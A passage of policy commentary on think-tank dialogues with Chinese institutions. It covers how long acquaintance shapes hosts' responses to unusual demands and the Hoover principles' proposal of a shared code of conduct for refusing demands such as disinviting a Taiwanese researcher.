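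Repeated meetings make all of this easier. A host who has known a colleague for years can tell an unusual demand from a habitual one, which an outsider with a list of warning signs cannot do. But long acquaintance also makes hosts reluctant to lose a partner, so they may begin to excuse what they would once have refused. Hass says progress in the Brookings dialogue has been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. An unproductive meeting is therefore poor evidence of sabotage.

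Hosts can also support each other. If one institute refuses to disinvite a Taiwanese researcher, a Chinese partner can take the meeting to a rival that will. The Hoover principles recommend that think tanks agree on a common code of conduct for exchanges with China, so that each loses less by refusing. Such a code could become a shared blacklist of Chinese institutions. To prevent this, it would have to list the demands that hosts refuse and leave out the names of people they suspect.
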